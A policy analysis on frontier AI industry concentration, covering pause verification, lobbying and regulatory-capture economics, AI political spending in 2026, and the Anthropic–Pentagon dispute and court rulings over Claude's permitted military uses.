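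In that plan, other governments would do some of the monitoring that rival companies do now. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and every founding member's leaders would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. By contrast, no other government could stop a single national project. The note tentatively favours the idea but lists concentration of power among the main concerns, and the United States would hold 52% of the votes. China could join, but not as a founding member. If it stayed out, each side would still have to verify the other from outside.

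A third argument for consolidation rests on a confusion between companies and countries. Gan observes that rivals cooperate more easily when there are few of them, and that a pause between two leading AI powers would have this advantage. But the parties would be two governments, however many companies each country had, so merging companies within a country wouldn't make an agreement easier. Moving chips out of a third country might, because one fewer government would have to sign.

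### Why the other side might trust it less

A state can classify its project, vet all its staff and punish those who leak information. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests giving staff of a US government project stronger whistleblower protection and a formal way to dissent, with a representative to protect their anonymity. These ideas are sensible, but the reports would go to the project's own leaders and internal auditors. Chinese inspectors would see the reports only if a treaty gave them access.

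A treaty could give inspectors the right to interview staff, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does, and Scher suggests offering whistleblowers money and asylum for their families. The convention also allows short-notice inspections of any site, which the host country can't refuse. No country has ever requested one, so a verifier shouldn't count on governments to use their strongest powers.

Suspicion also depends on how quickly a breach could succeed. In Gan's model, monitoring deters a secret restart only if the other country would discover it in time to respond. The less time that country has, the more monitoring it needs, until the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. In Gan's illustrative calculation, the leader pauses, and a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch up by cheating. The agreement is worthwhile as long as catching up takes at least 6.9 months.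 But computing power keeps growing during the pause, which shortens the catch-up time, so the agreement stops being worthwhile after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend that to about 32 months, while doubling it would mean the agreement was never worthwhile.

Gan finds that a follower with as much computing power as the leader, as in this example, would catch up in 4.4 months, and that deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Since 4.4 months is less than 6.9, monitoring would have to cost over a third less than Gan assumes for the agreement to be worthwhile even at the start.

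Gan treats each country as a single actor, but the model gives a rough idea of how consolidation might matter. In it, research speeds up with the square root of computing power. A state project that openly broke the agreement could use all twenty sites for one AI model. That is five times as many sites as each of the five companies has, so its research would go about 2.2 times as fast as one company's. The government with five companies could seize their chips and do the same, but it would first have to combine five sets of staff and software, and thousands of employees would see it happening, which would give the other country some warning.

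A small reduction in response time could outweigh the savings in staff. In Gan's model, the monitoring a country needs is inversely proportional to the time it has to respond. If a single project cut that time from 12 months to 11, the extra monitoring would cancel almost all of the 9% that the verifier saved by dealing with one organisation. This estimate combines two sets of made-up numbers, so it can't settle the matter, but it suggests that a faster breakout is a bigger concern than needing a few more auditors.

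### What the United States and China have agreed

The two governments are still a long way from any of this. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, and that they had agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents (ChinaTechNews, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Both measures depend on each country choosing to tell the other the truth. Bessent also said that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but neither side has explained how that would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge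 of military AI*, 2026). The American proposal for incident alerts left out chip export controls (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026), although the chip supply is probably the easiest place for a verifier to begin.

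## How a few companies influence the people who write their rules

Regulators, auditors and treaty verifiers check developers against rules that somebody else writes, so a developer can make compliance much easier by influencing the people who write them. Economists have three well-known theories of how companies do this, and the number of companies matters in all three, for different reasons.

### When lobbying pays for itself

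In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson asked why some groups organise to defend their interests and others don't. A favourable rule usually helps every company in an industry, including those that did nothing to get it, so each would rather let the others pay. A company will fund a campaign alone only if its own share of the gain exceeds the cost. Suppose a rule is worth 60 to an industry of equal companies, and lobbying for it costs 15. With three companies, each gains 20 and would pay the full 15 if nobody else did. With six, each gains 10, so none would pay for the lobbying alone.

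The companies' market shares matter as well as how many companies there are. If one of the six has 40% of the market, it gains 24, so it pays the whole cost and the other five benefit for free. Six companies are also few enough to agree to contribute 2.5 each, perhaps through a trade association. Sixty companies would find it harder to reach such an agreement.

In frontier AI, the possible gains are so large that Olson's problem hardly arises. If a law were worth $1.5 billion to the industry and a campaign for it cost $15 million, a company could pay for the whole campaign and at least break even, even if a hundred companies shared the gain equally. A fall from six developers to three would therefore change little. The public finds it much harder to organize. If the same law cost 100 million users $15 each, they would lose $1.5 billion in total, but none would lose enough to justify hiring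 a lobbyist. As American Affairs notes, companies can promote their interests much more easily than scattered groups can, and this is true whether an industry has six companies or sixty.

### Rules that keep rivals out

George Stigler argued in 1971 that established companies prefer a rule that keeps rivals out to a subsidy, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who take a share of it. He pointed out that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not let in a single new major airline since its creation in 1938. Each company gets more of the benefit from such a rule when there are few companies to protect.

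A safety rule can have the same effect without mentioning newcomers. If complying costs $50 million a year, that is 5% of one developer's $1 billion research budget but half of another's $100 million budget.

Effects on competition came up in only three of the 17 interviews that Wei and colleagues held with AI policy experts in early 2024. One economist said the theory "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs", because a company that can afford such a run can afford the paperwork. That argument is convincing for a seventh frontier developer, but less so for the companies behind the frontier. Many customers could use their cheaper models instead, and a costly rule might drive these companies out.

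### Paying for silence

In 1991 Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole published a model in which a legislature relies on an agency to find out what a company knows about its own costs. If the agency reports that the costs are low, the legislature will cut the price the company can charge. To keep officials from reporting low costs, the company will offer them anything up to the amount it would lose from the cut. The legislature can respond by rewarding officials for reporting what they find, or by changing the rules so that the company loses less when they do.

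An AI agency might find that a model is more dangerous than its developer has admitted, and an honest report might delay the release. One of Wei and colleagues' experts predicted that industry would compete to hire whoever wrote the first AI rules. An official who hopes for such a job has a reason to soften the report, even if the developer never offers a bribe.

A fall from six developers to two could make an official's silence about a problem much more valuable to a developer, because larger stakes and fewer informed rivals reinforce each other. If, to use invented figures, delays would cost the industry $1.2 billion, divided equally, each developer would lose $200 million if there were six and $600 million if there were two. Silence is worthless if a rival exposes the problem anyway. If each rival has a 30% chance of doing so, the problem stays secret 17% of the time with six developers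 and 70% of the time with two. The official's silence is then worth about $34 million to one of six developers and $420 million to one of two.

### What happened to lobbying after mergers

*Political Power and Market Power* (Cowgill, Prat and Valletti, 2024) tests whether American companies lobby more after they merge. It uses records of mergers, federal lobbying and campaign contributions from 1999 to 2017 for about 15,000 companies, most of them publicly traded. It compares what each merged company spent with what the original companies together had spent before the merger, so combining two existing lobbying budgets would not count as an increase.

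Companies choose when to merge, so a simple comparison could mislead. Foreign competition, for example, might push companies both to merge and to ask the government for help. The economists therefore used two research designs:

- An event study compared spending before and after each merger with spending by companies that weren't merging at the time. It allowed for revenue, industry trends and each company's habits over the election cycle.
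- An exposure design used the fact that mergers come in waves, which reach different industries at different times. The economists predicted each company's mergers from the industries it had started in, and used only the predicted part to estimate the effect on lobbying. This reduces the influence of whatever was going on inside the company.

In the event study, the average merger raised lobbying spending by about $70,000 per half-year. In the exposure design, the increase was between $140,000 and $180,000. These estimates range from roughly 15% to 35% of what merging companies spent on average. Campaign contributions also rose by $4,000 to $10,000 per half-year, but this result was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis.

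The increase in lobbying spending came mainly from large companies. A merger added about $66,000 per half-year among companies with above-median revenue and about $16,000 among smaller ones, though the smaller increase could easily be due to chance. Mergers within one industry had a larger effect than mergers across industries. Trade associations also spent more than $150,000 extra on lobbying per half-year for each merger between companies in their industry.

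Some of the increase lasted because companies had set up their own lobbying teams. In the event study, a merger raised the chance that a company had started one by about 1.5 percentage points, at a time when few companies lobbied at all. Once a company had a team, it lobbied in 87% of the remaining half-years.

Companies might lobby to get a merger approved. Cowgill and colleagues found little sign of extra lobbying in the six months before mergers, perhaps because American authorities asked for more information about fewer than 4% of the mergers reported to them. Authorities would probably examine a merger between two frontier developers much more closely, so the companies might well start lobbying earlier.

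Cowgill and colleagues call their results "far from conclusive". They did not trace which policies the extra money was meant to influence, or whether it did. They do cite earlier research suggesting that politically well-connected companies are more likely to avoid enforcement, which is a more relevant concern for AI oversight.

### Gains that competition eats away

Cowgill and colleagues explain the increase with a model in which companies first lobby for a rule, such as an import tax or a barrier to newcomers, that raises demand for their products, and then compete for customers. When there are several companies, each responds to the higher demand by producing more, which pushes the price back down and passes part of the gain to customers. A monopoly can limit output and keep more of the gain, so it will spend more to get the rule.

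In the model, the price is A + R − Q, where A is the size of the market, R is the strength of the favourable rule and Q is the industry's total output. Each unit costs 1 to make. The rule harms the public, which the regulator values at wR²/2, and companies must offer at least that much in lobbying to get it. The paper works through one and two companies in detail. With N equal companies, the same assumptions give

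R = 2c(A − 1)/(w − 2c), where c = N/(N + 1)²

The table uses A = 11 and w = 2, chosen only for illustration.

| Equal companies | Strength of the rule they obtain | Total lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.2 | 0.03 |
| 6 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 8.2 |
| 1 | 3.3 | 11.1 |

Sixty companies hardly lobby at all, because competition would take away nearly everything they gained. A fall from six companies to three almost triples total lobbying, and a further fall to one doubles it. By contrast, most of the reduction in the overseer's workload comes before the number of companies reaches six. An overseer that welcomed mergers among the last six developers would therefore save relatively little time and might face much heavier lobbying.

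The model assumes that a rule that helps one company helps them all. If a leading company wants a rule and its challenger opposes it, each spends money partly to counter the other, and a merger ends that contest. An earlier version of the paper, Cowgill, Prat and Valletti (2022), concluded that concentration could therefore either increase or reduce the demand for regulation. For AI developers, the case where companies disagree about a rule may matter more than the case the model assumes.

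### Concentrated industries and concentrated lobbying

*Testing Political Antitrust* (McCarty and Shahshahani, 2023), another large study of the same period, did not find this pattern. It analysed nearly a million American lobbying records from 1999 to 2017 and found no strong link between how concentrated an industry's sales were in a few companies and how concentrated its lobbying was. In some versions of the analysis, the relationship was negative. Only about 39 of the 100 companies with the highest revenue in a typical year were also among the 100 that spent most on lobbying.

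The two studies partly measure different things. McCarty and Shahshahani studied how lobbying was divided among companies, while Cowgill and colleagues studied how much lobbying there was. If a merger leads every company in an industry to lobby 20% more, total lobbying rises but each company's share stays the same.

McCarty and Shahshahani found that concentrated industries did not spend a larger share of their revenue on lobbying, and that companies spent a smaller share as they grew. Cowgill and colleagues found that companies lobbied more after merging than they had separately, although size alone would predict that two equal companies would lobby less. Their study is the better guide to what a merger does because it followed the same companies before and after. McCarty and Shahshahani describe their work as primarily descriptive, but it is a good reason to doubt that concentrated industries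 always dominate politics.

Both studies rely on what companies disclose. The Sling objects that a lot of corporate influence never appears in lobbying reports, so a company could gain power without the figures changing. Katic and Mizruchi studied 120 countries from 1988 to 2010 and found that those with more concentrated economies were less democratic. But the concentration of a whole economy is very different from the number of companies in one industry.

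### Studies of influence on AI policy

Research on AI companies has focused on how they exert influence. Wei and colleagues showed experts a list of methods and asked which mattered most. Agenda-setting, or influencing which problems and solutions policymakers discuss, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence through academia in 10, and control of information in nine. Donations and gifts came up in only four, which would be surprising after the spending of 2026. The researchers did not interview anyone then working for a company that developed general-purpose models, and they found some of the experts through personal referrals.

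One interviewee thought companies influenced governments most by appearing to have reached an industry consensus, because governments tend to defer to one. Six companies can reach a consensus far more easily than sixty, and the White House accord had only six signatories. Others worried that voluntary commitments would set the agenda for later laws.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, listed 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and private meetings to "ethics washing", and searched 100 news articles for them. They took 25 articles from their own group's collection and 75 from Reuters coverage around the AI summits of 2023 to 2025. They found 249 instances across 89 of the articles. The most common involved shaping public debate, or ignoring and stretching existing laws. The argument that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 16% of the articles.

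Those numbers depend heavily on which articles were chosen and who read them. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the hand-picked articles but only 3% of those from Reuters. Two people read each article. At first they agreed completely on only 21 of the 100 and had no mechanism in common for 35, and they settled their differences by discussion. Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure how much capture occurs. Many of the 249 instances would count as influence rather than capture under Wei and colleagues' stricter test, since a company can exaggerate what its product does without causing a bad policy.

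Neither study compares industries with different numbers of companies. Interviews and news articles can show how Microsoft or OpenAI approaches officials, but not whether officials would have resisted better if there had been twenty such companies. The merger research is more useful for answering that question, even though it isn't about AI.

### What developers spent on lobbying in 2026

AI lobbying spending in the United States reached a record $130 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026). In the first half of 2026, two newer developers sharply increased their federal lobbying spending, with OpenAI nearly doubling its total to $2.22 million and Anthropic nearly tripling its total to $3.53 million, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft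 about $5 million, similar to earlier years. In the third quarter, OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million combined, 61% more than a year before, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*.

Of these companies, Meta spends the most on lobbying. It reported $7.1 million for the first quarter (Fortune, 2026) and $5.9 million for the third (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). Those two quarters total $13 million, more than CAISI's annual budget. Not all of that money went to lobbying on AI, because Meta also lobbies on issues such as privacy and children's safety. Issue One, a group that campaigns for political reform, counted 324 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI in the second quarter, or about three for every five members of Congress.

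OpenAI and Anthropic spent a combined $5.75 million on lobbying in the half-year, about $3 million more than a year earlier, even though they remained rivals. A merger that raised their spending by 15% to 35% would have added less, between $0.9 million and $2 million. The prospect of new laws seems to affect lobbying at least as much as the number of developers does.

### Developers on opposite sides

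The companies and their allies also spent heavily on the November midterm elections, mostly through super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited amounts on a campaign if they don't coordinate with the candidate. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The money came from two opposing networks.

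Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among its biggest donors. The Public First network wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic has donated $40 million to the network's Public First Action, according to *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026).

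The two networks spent the most against each other in June, in a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act on AI safety, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the winner didn't share Leading the Future's views either.

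A merger between OpenAI and Anthropic might have ended this contest. If the merged company's allies had spent only the $8.1 million against Bores, influence measured in dollars would have fallen by almost two-thirds, but politicians would have heard from only one side. Rivalry among developers protects officials from capture much less when the developers all want the same thing, which may be true of faster approval for data centres.

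### The midterm results

Neither network did well in November. Leading the Future spent $4.8 million, its most on any competitive general election race, to support Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina who lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews. Stan reports that most Republicans either network supported in the closest races also lost. Leading the Future started with about $100 million and finished with just over $20 million. Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

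*Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about AI and cryptocurrency groups combined. By the morning after the election, the candidates they supported had lost nine of the twelve competitive races that had been called. The groups had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. Cryptocurrency groups provided about two-thirds of all the money, so these totals are a poor guide to how AI groups did on their own.

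A high win rate can overstate a political group's influence on elections. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, shows that the main cryptocurrency network won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 that were in doubt. Leading the Future also spent most of its general election money on safe seats. That money probably changed no results, but it went to people who will now vote on AI laws, and some of them may be grateful to the industry.

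### Whether a few large companies attract more scrutiny

Well-known companies may find it harder to get favours quietly. Journalists can follow six developers much more closely than sixty, and a politician who helps a well-known developer risks being attacked for it at the next election. If this effect were strong enough, concentration might even make capture harder.

Merged companies might lobby more simply to defend themselves against hostile attention, so Cowgill and colleagues tested whether mergers attract more of it. Their measure of political risk was how much time managers spend discussing it in quarterly calls with investors. Overall, political risk did not rise after a merger, and by one measure the tone of the political discussion became slightly more positive. The data covered only about a third of the main sample, and they record what managers chose to tell investors, which may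 differ from what the press or the public thought. Still, the result does not support the idea that mergers bring more scrutiny.

The midterms offer better support. Andrews called her opponent "Data Center Darline", and on the same day voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that voter anger about data centres helped several Democrats win. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the AI super PACs had noticed the mood before election day and were changing tactics. But the backlash may have had little to do with concentration, because data centres annoy their neighbours however many developers there are.

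Public anger is also most effective against things people can see. A voter can object to a data centre down the road, but is unlikely to hear that an agency has changed the definition of a serious incident or raised the amount of computing power at which a rule applies. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies prefer to fight in the "technical weeds", where they know more than anyone else. Scrutiny may therefore lead companies to focus less on elections and more on the details of rules, which few people follow.

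### Strict safety rules that resemble capture

When a large developer asks for regulation, critics often suspect the motive Stigler described. Anthropic has campaigned for new "guardrails", and Earle reports that some members of Congress see this as an attempt to shut out competitors. The suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic could probably afford to comply more easily than a smaller rival. But if the rule also prevented a disaster that the smaller rival might have caused, the public would be better off, and the rule would not count as capture because it would not meet the first step of Wei and colleagues' test.

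A company's motives for supporting a rule are a poor way to judge it. One person interviewed by Wei and colleagues suggested that large companies like to turn their existing practices into law, which requires no change from them and forces competitors to catch up. A minimum standard based on the best safeguards already in use, like the one FAR.AI published, would have the same effect. It would still be a good rule if the safeguards worked and the companies it covered were dangerous without them.

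The details of a rule make capture easier to detect. Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion spending threshold would make a poor barrier to entry, because it exempts start-ups. A large developer that lobbied to extend the same paperwork to start-ups would need to explain what danger start-ups posed. If it couldn't, there would be much stronger reason to suspect capture.

Developers that oppose strict rules have interests too. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some companies that complain of regulatory capture, since complaining can be a way to defeat a rule they dislike. An official who rejected every strict rule that a large company supported could give other large companies what they wanted.

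## When developers and the government need each other

Some of the officials whom developers lobby are also their customers. The US government buys AI from frontier developers, works with them on national security and tests their models. An official who needs a developer's help may treat it leniently even if the developer never asks.

### Buyer, partner, investor and regulator

A developer's relationship with the government usually begins with a purchase. American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A month later Anthropic announced a deal to supply a government version of Claude to civilian agencies, Congress and the courts.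 If a regulator withdrew such a model, the rest of the government would have to move its work to a replacement.

Partnership creates a less visible kind of dependence. Officials want access to unreleased models, for example to find weaknesses in government networks before foreign hackers do. They also want the developer's engineers to help when something goes wrong. A developer can stop volunteering access or help without breaking any law.

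A government that buys shares in a developer also loses money when the company does. Suppose it is deciding whether to suspend one of the company's models for three months because of a safety flaw. The table uses invented figures to add up what the suspension would cost the government.

| The government's roles | Extra cost of a suspension | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator only | $5 million in staff and legal fees | $5 million |
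| Also a buyer | $200 million to switch suppliers | $205 million |
| Also a partner | $300 million in weaker cyber defence | $505 million |
| Also an investor | $2 billion, if it owns 10% of a company that loses $20 billion in value | About $2.5 billion |

If the government values the harm a suspension would prevent at $1 billion, suspending the model is worthwhile for the government before it buys the shares, but not afterward. Much of the $20 billion the company lost might go to competitors as customers switched, so a suspension could benefit the public even if it left the Treasury worse off.

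In practice, the officials who bear these costs are different from those who oversee developers. A testing agency doesn't pay for the Pentagon's software, so it has little reason of its own to worry about replacing that software. The costs are more likely to affect oversight when someone senior to both agencies, such as a president, makes the decision.

Contracts with developers are much better documented than government shareholdings. The best-known federal stake in the AI supply chain is in the chipmaker Intel. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take about 10% of the company for $8.9 billion, using grants it had already awarded to Intel. Intel isn't a frontier developer, but the purchase is a precedent for taking shares in a technology company that Washington considers strategic.

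Officials can also have investments in the industry. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, still held stakes in at least 449 companies with ties to AI. Sacks had ethics waivers from the White House and denied any conflict of interest. Only a few of those companies could have been frontier developers, so the total is poor evidence that Sacks had a stake in any of them.

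### Why fewer projects might mean closer ties

Forethought's note on a single Western project includes an argument about officials' limited time, which would apply to any fall in the number of developers:

1. Frontier projects will work closely with the US government, however many projects there are.
2. The government has limited capacity for close relationships. As Forethought points out, "there's only one President".
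3. With fewer projects, each one will therefore become more closely integrated with the government.
4. Closer integration gives a project access to government resources other than AI, and makes the project and the government less independent of each other.

This would add to the concentration of power that Forethought fears. If a government worked closely with the only project, a small group in charge of both would have a better chance of seizing power permanently. With several projects, people outside the government's control would still have comparable AI systems if it misused one of them.

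Suppose senior officials have 60 hours a month for frontier developers. Six developers would get 10 hours each, three would get 20, and one would get all 60. But officials might have no use for more than 15 hours with each company. In that case, a fall from six developers to four would bring every company up to 15 hours, and further mergers would free officials for other work.

A sole developer might also get more attention because so much depended on it, and not because officials had time to spare. If spare time were the cause, the government could limit how many senior officials dealt with each developer, but officials would find ways around that limit if the cause were the developer's importance.

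The argument is weakest where it infers lost independence from attention, because an official can spend an hour with a company either questioning it or helping it. President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic a lot of attention in February 2026, and by March the company was suing their administration.

Researchers could test the claim about time using officials' calendars and visitor logs. If six developers each get 10 hours of officials' time and two of them merge, Forethought's argument implies that the five remaining companies will get 12 hours each, so the four that didn't merge would gain time. If officials instead divide their time by company size, the merged company would get 20 hours and the other four would stay at 10.

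Researchers would then have to show that the extra time made officials less independent. They could check whether agencies opened fewer investigations into companies that senior officials met more often, after allowing for how well those companies behaved. The Australian study of 96 regulators gives the argument some support, since agencies that oversaw few companies tended to prosecute less, but it concerned inspectors, not heads of government. The American defence industry might offer a closer test, because the number of main aerospace and defence contractors fell from 51 to five during the 1990s. Evidence that officials met the remaining contractors more often and still penalised them as readily would count against Forethought's argument.

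### The disagreement over permitted uses

Anthropic's relationship with the Pentagon is unusually well documented because it ended up in court. Anthropic had always limited the military's use of Claude. Its terms allowed the Pentagon to use the model to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual, as Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used the model. While they were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months.

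In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a military AI platform. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on surveillance and autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Hegseth told the department to put an "any lawful use" clause into all its AI contracts.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also argued that "lawful" was too weak a limit because AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. But he accepted that the military might prefer another supplier, and repeatedly offered to help it switch.

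Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the military had no interest in either of the uses Anthropic prohibited: mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, and autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, the dispute was mainly about who should decide which uses to allow. In the Pentagon's view, a supplier that blocked lawful uses of an important tool would be interfering with military command.

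Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes a reasonable case for that position. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but argues that the military faces uncertainty when a supplier of something essential keeps control over its lawful uses. Commanders may not want to ask in the middle of an operation whether a company's lawyers would consider a drone autonomous. Anthropic replied that it had never objected to a particular operation, and that its exceptions concerned broad areas of use, not operational decisions.

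### From an ultimatum to a blacklist

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But he also said the Pentagon had "many other vendors" that had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier on national security grounds.

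Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it considers essential for national defence. In making both threats, he treated Anthropic as too dangerous to use but also too valuable to do without.

Amodei refused on 26 February, saying the company could not "in good conscience" agree. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then barred military contractors and their partners from any commercial activity with Anthropic, and allowed six months for another provider to take over its services, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026).

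Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to replace Anthropic in classified military systems. OpenAI said it had sought similar protections against surveillance and autonomous weapons, but it later had to amend the agreement (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as 'supply chain risk'*). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the rushed deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

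The formal designation followed on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice the next day. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei said the written notice covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of military contracts, which was much narrower than the ban Hegseth had announced.

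Members of both parties objected to the designation. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, called it a dangerous misuse of a tool meant for technology that adversaries control. Neil Chilson, a Republican and former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, thought it looked like "massive overreach".

### Two laws and two courts

The Pentagon had used two laws against Anthropic, so on 9 March the company sued in two courts. A federal district court in California took the case about a law on military purchasing, along with constitutional claims against the wider government ban. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, took the case about the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

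| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | California district court | Blocked the government's actions for the time being |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Let the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic stand while the case continued |
| 27 August | California district court | Struck down the designation and most of the wider ban |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the exclusion under the 2018 law, by two votes to one |

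In April the D.C. Circuit weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtained AI during a war with Iran if it ruled for Anthropic. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* notes that Anthropic had presented evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. The two early rulings left Anthropic unable to sign new defence contracts but free to keep working for other agencies.

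At the D.C. Circuit's hearing in May, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said the main issue was trust and that Anthropic might add "new red lines" later. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* reports that the judges pressed both sides. Judge Karen Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach". Judge Gregory Katsas, who was more sympathetic to the Pentagon, said the AI it would need in three months would be very different from the AI it was using, so the government had reason to worry about more than the current model. Anthropic's lawyer answered that a department that didn't trust a supplier could simply stop buying from it.

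Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, agreed with Anthropic on most points. In August she found that the government's entire written rationale was a four-page memo that officials wrote after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. The government had first argued that Anthropic could tamper with Claude through a back door in military systems. By August neither side disputed that Anthropic had no such access, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings nobody fully understands.

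The remaining claim was that Anthropic's criticism in the press made it untrustworthy. Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and had denied it a fair chance to respond. MeriTalk reports that the ruling also covered orders by eight other agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, to stop using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon could still choose another supplier by lawful means under the ruling.

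A week after the ruling, Under Secretary Emil Michael said the Pentagon still designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). The exclusion under the 2018 law was in fact still in force. But the administration was not united, as Curi (2026) observed in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*.

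The D.C. Circuit then ruled for the Pentagon. The court held that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The majority also rejected the free speech and due process claims. Henderson dissented, arguing that a company that openly enforces limits on its product is not the sort of supply-chain risk the law covers.

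Lin's ruling remained in effect, so the Pentagon could exclude Claude from its own systems but could not enforce the wider ban on its contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The request was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the judges will probably agree, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

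Both courts' rulings allow the Pentagon to stop buying from a company whose terms it dislikes. It is harder to say whether the Pentagon may also label that company a security risk, which can reduce the company's business with other customers. The Pentagon's fear of losing access to an important system justified changing suppliers. That fear is a much weaker reason for Hegseth's order to contractors, because a contractor that used Claude to write advertising copy would not have endangered any military operation.

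### The government's interest in Mythos

The government kept trying to work with Anthropic throughout the dispute. Immediately after the February orders, the Pentagon was still pursuing a contract and told the company that the two sides were "very close". By May the administration was looking for a way to use Mythos, Anthropic's most powerful model at the time, against cyber threats. In August the government and Anthropic were still discussing a range of sensitive uses for the model.

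Lin thought this was inconsistent with a real fear that Anthropic would sabotage its software. That seems right, since nobody would ask a suspected saboteur to help defend government networks. But the government also worried that Anthropic might refuse to let it do something lawful. An agency could reasonably have that worry about weapons and still want the company's model to search for software flaws.

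Mythos also shows why counting suppliers can mislead. A government with six suppliers can easily replace any one of them if their models are about equally good. But if one model is far better than the rest at finding security flaws, the government needs that model's developer for this work almost as much as if it were the only supplier.

### How other suppliers changed the outcome

Hegseth could risk an ultimatum because other companies were willing to do the work. By June the Pentagon had completed about two-thirds of its move to other providers, and Michael said OpenAI's and Google's models were replacing Claude on classified networks with minimal disruption. The defence contractor Lockheed Martin also expected little trouble, because it was "not dependent on any single LLM [large language model] vendor".

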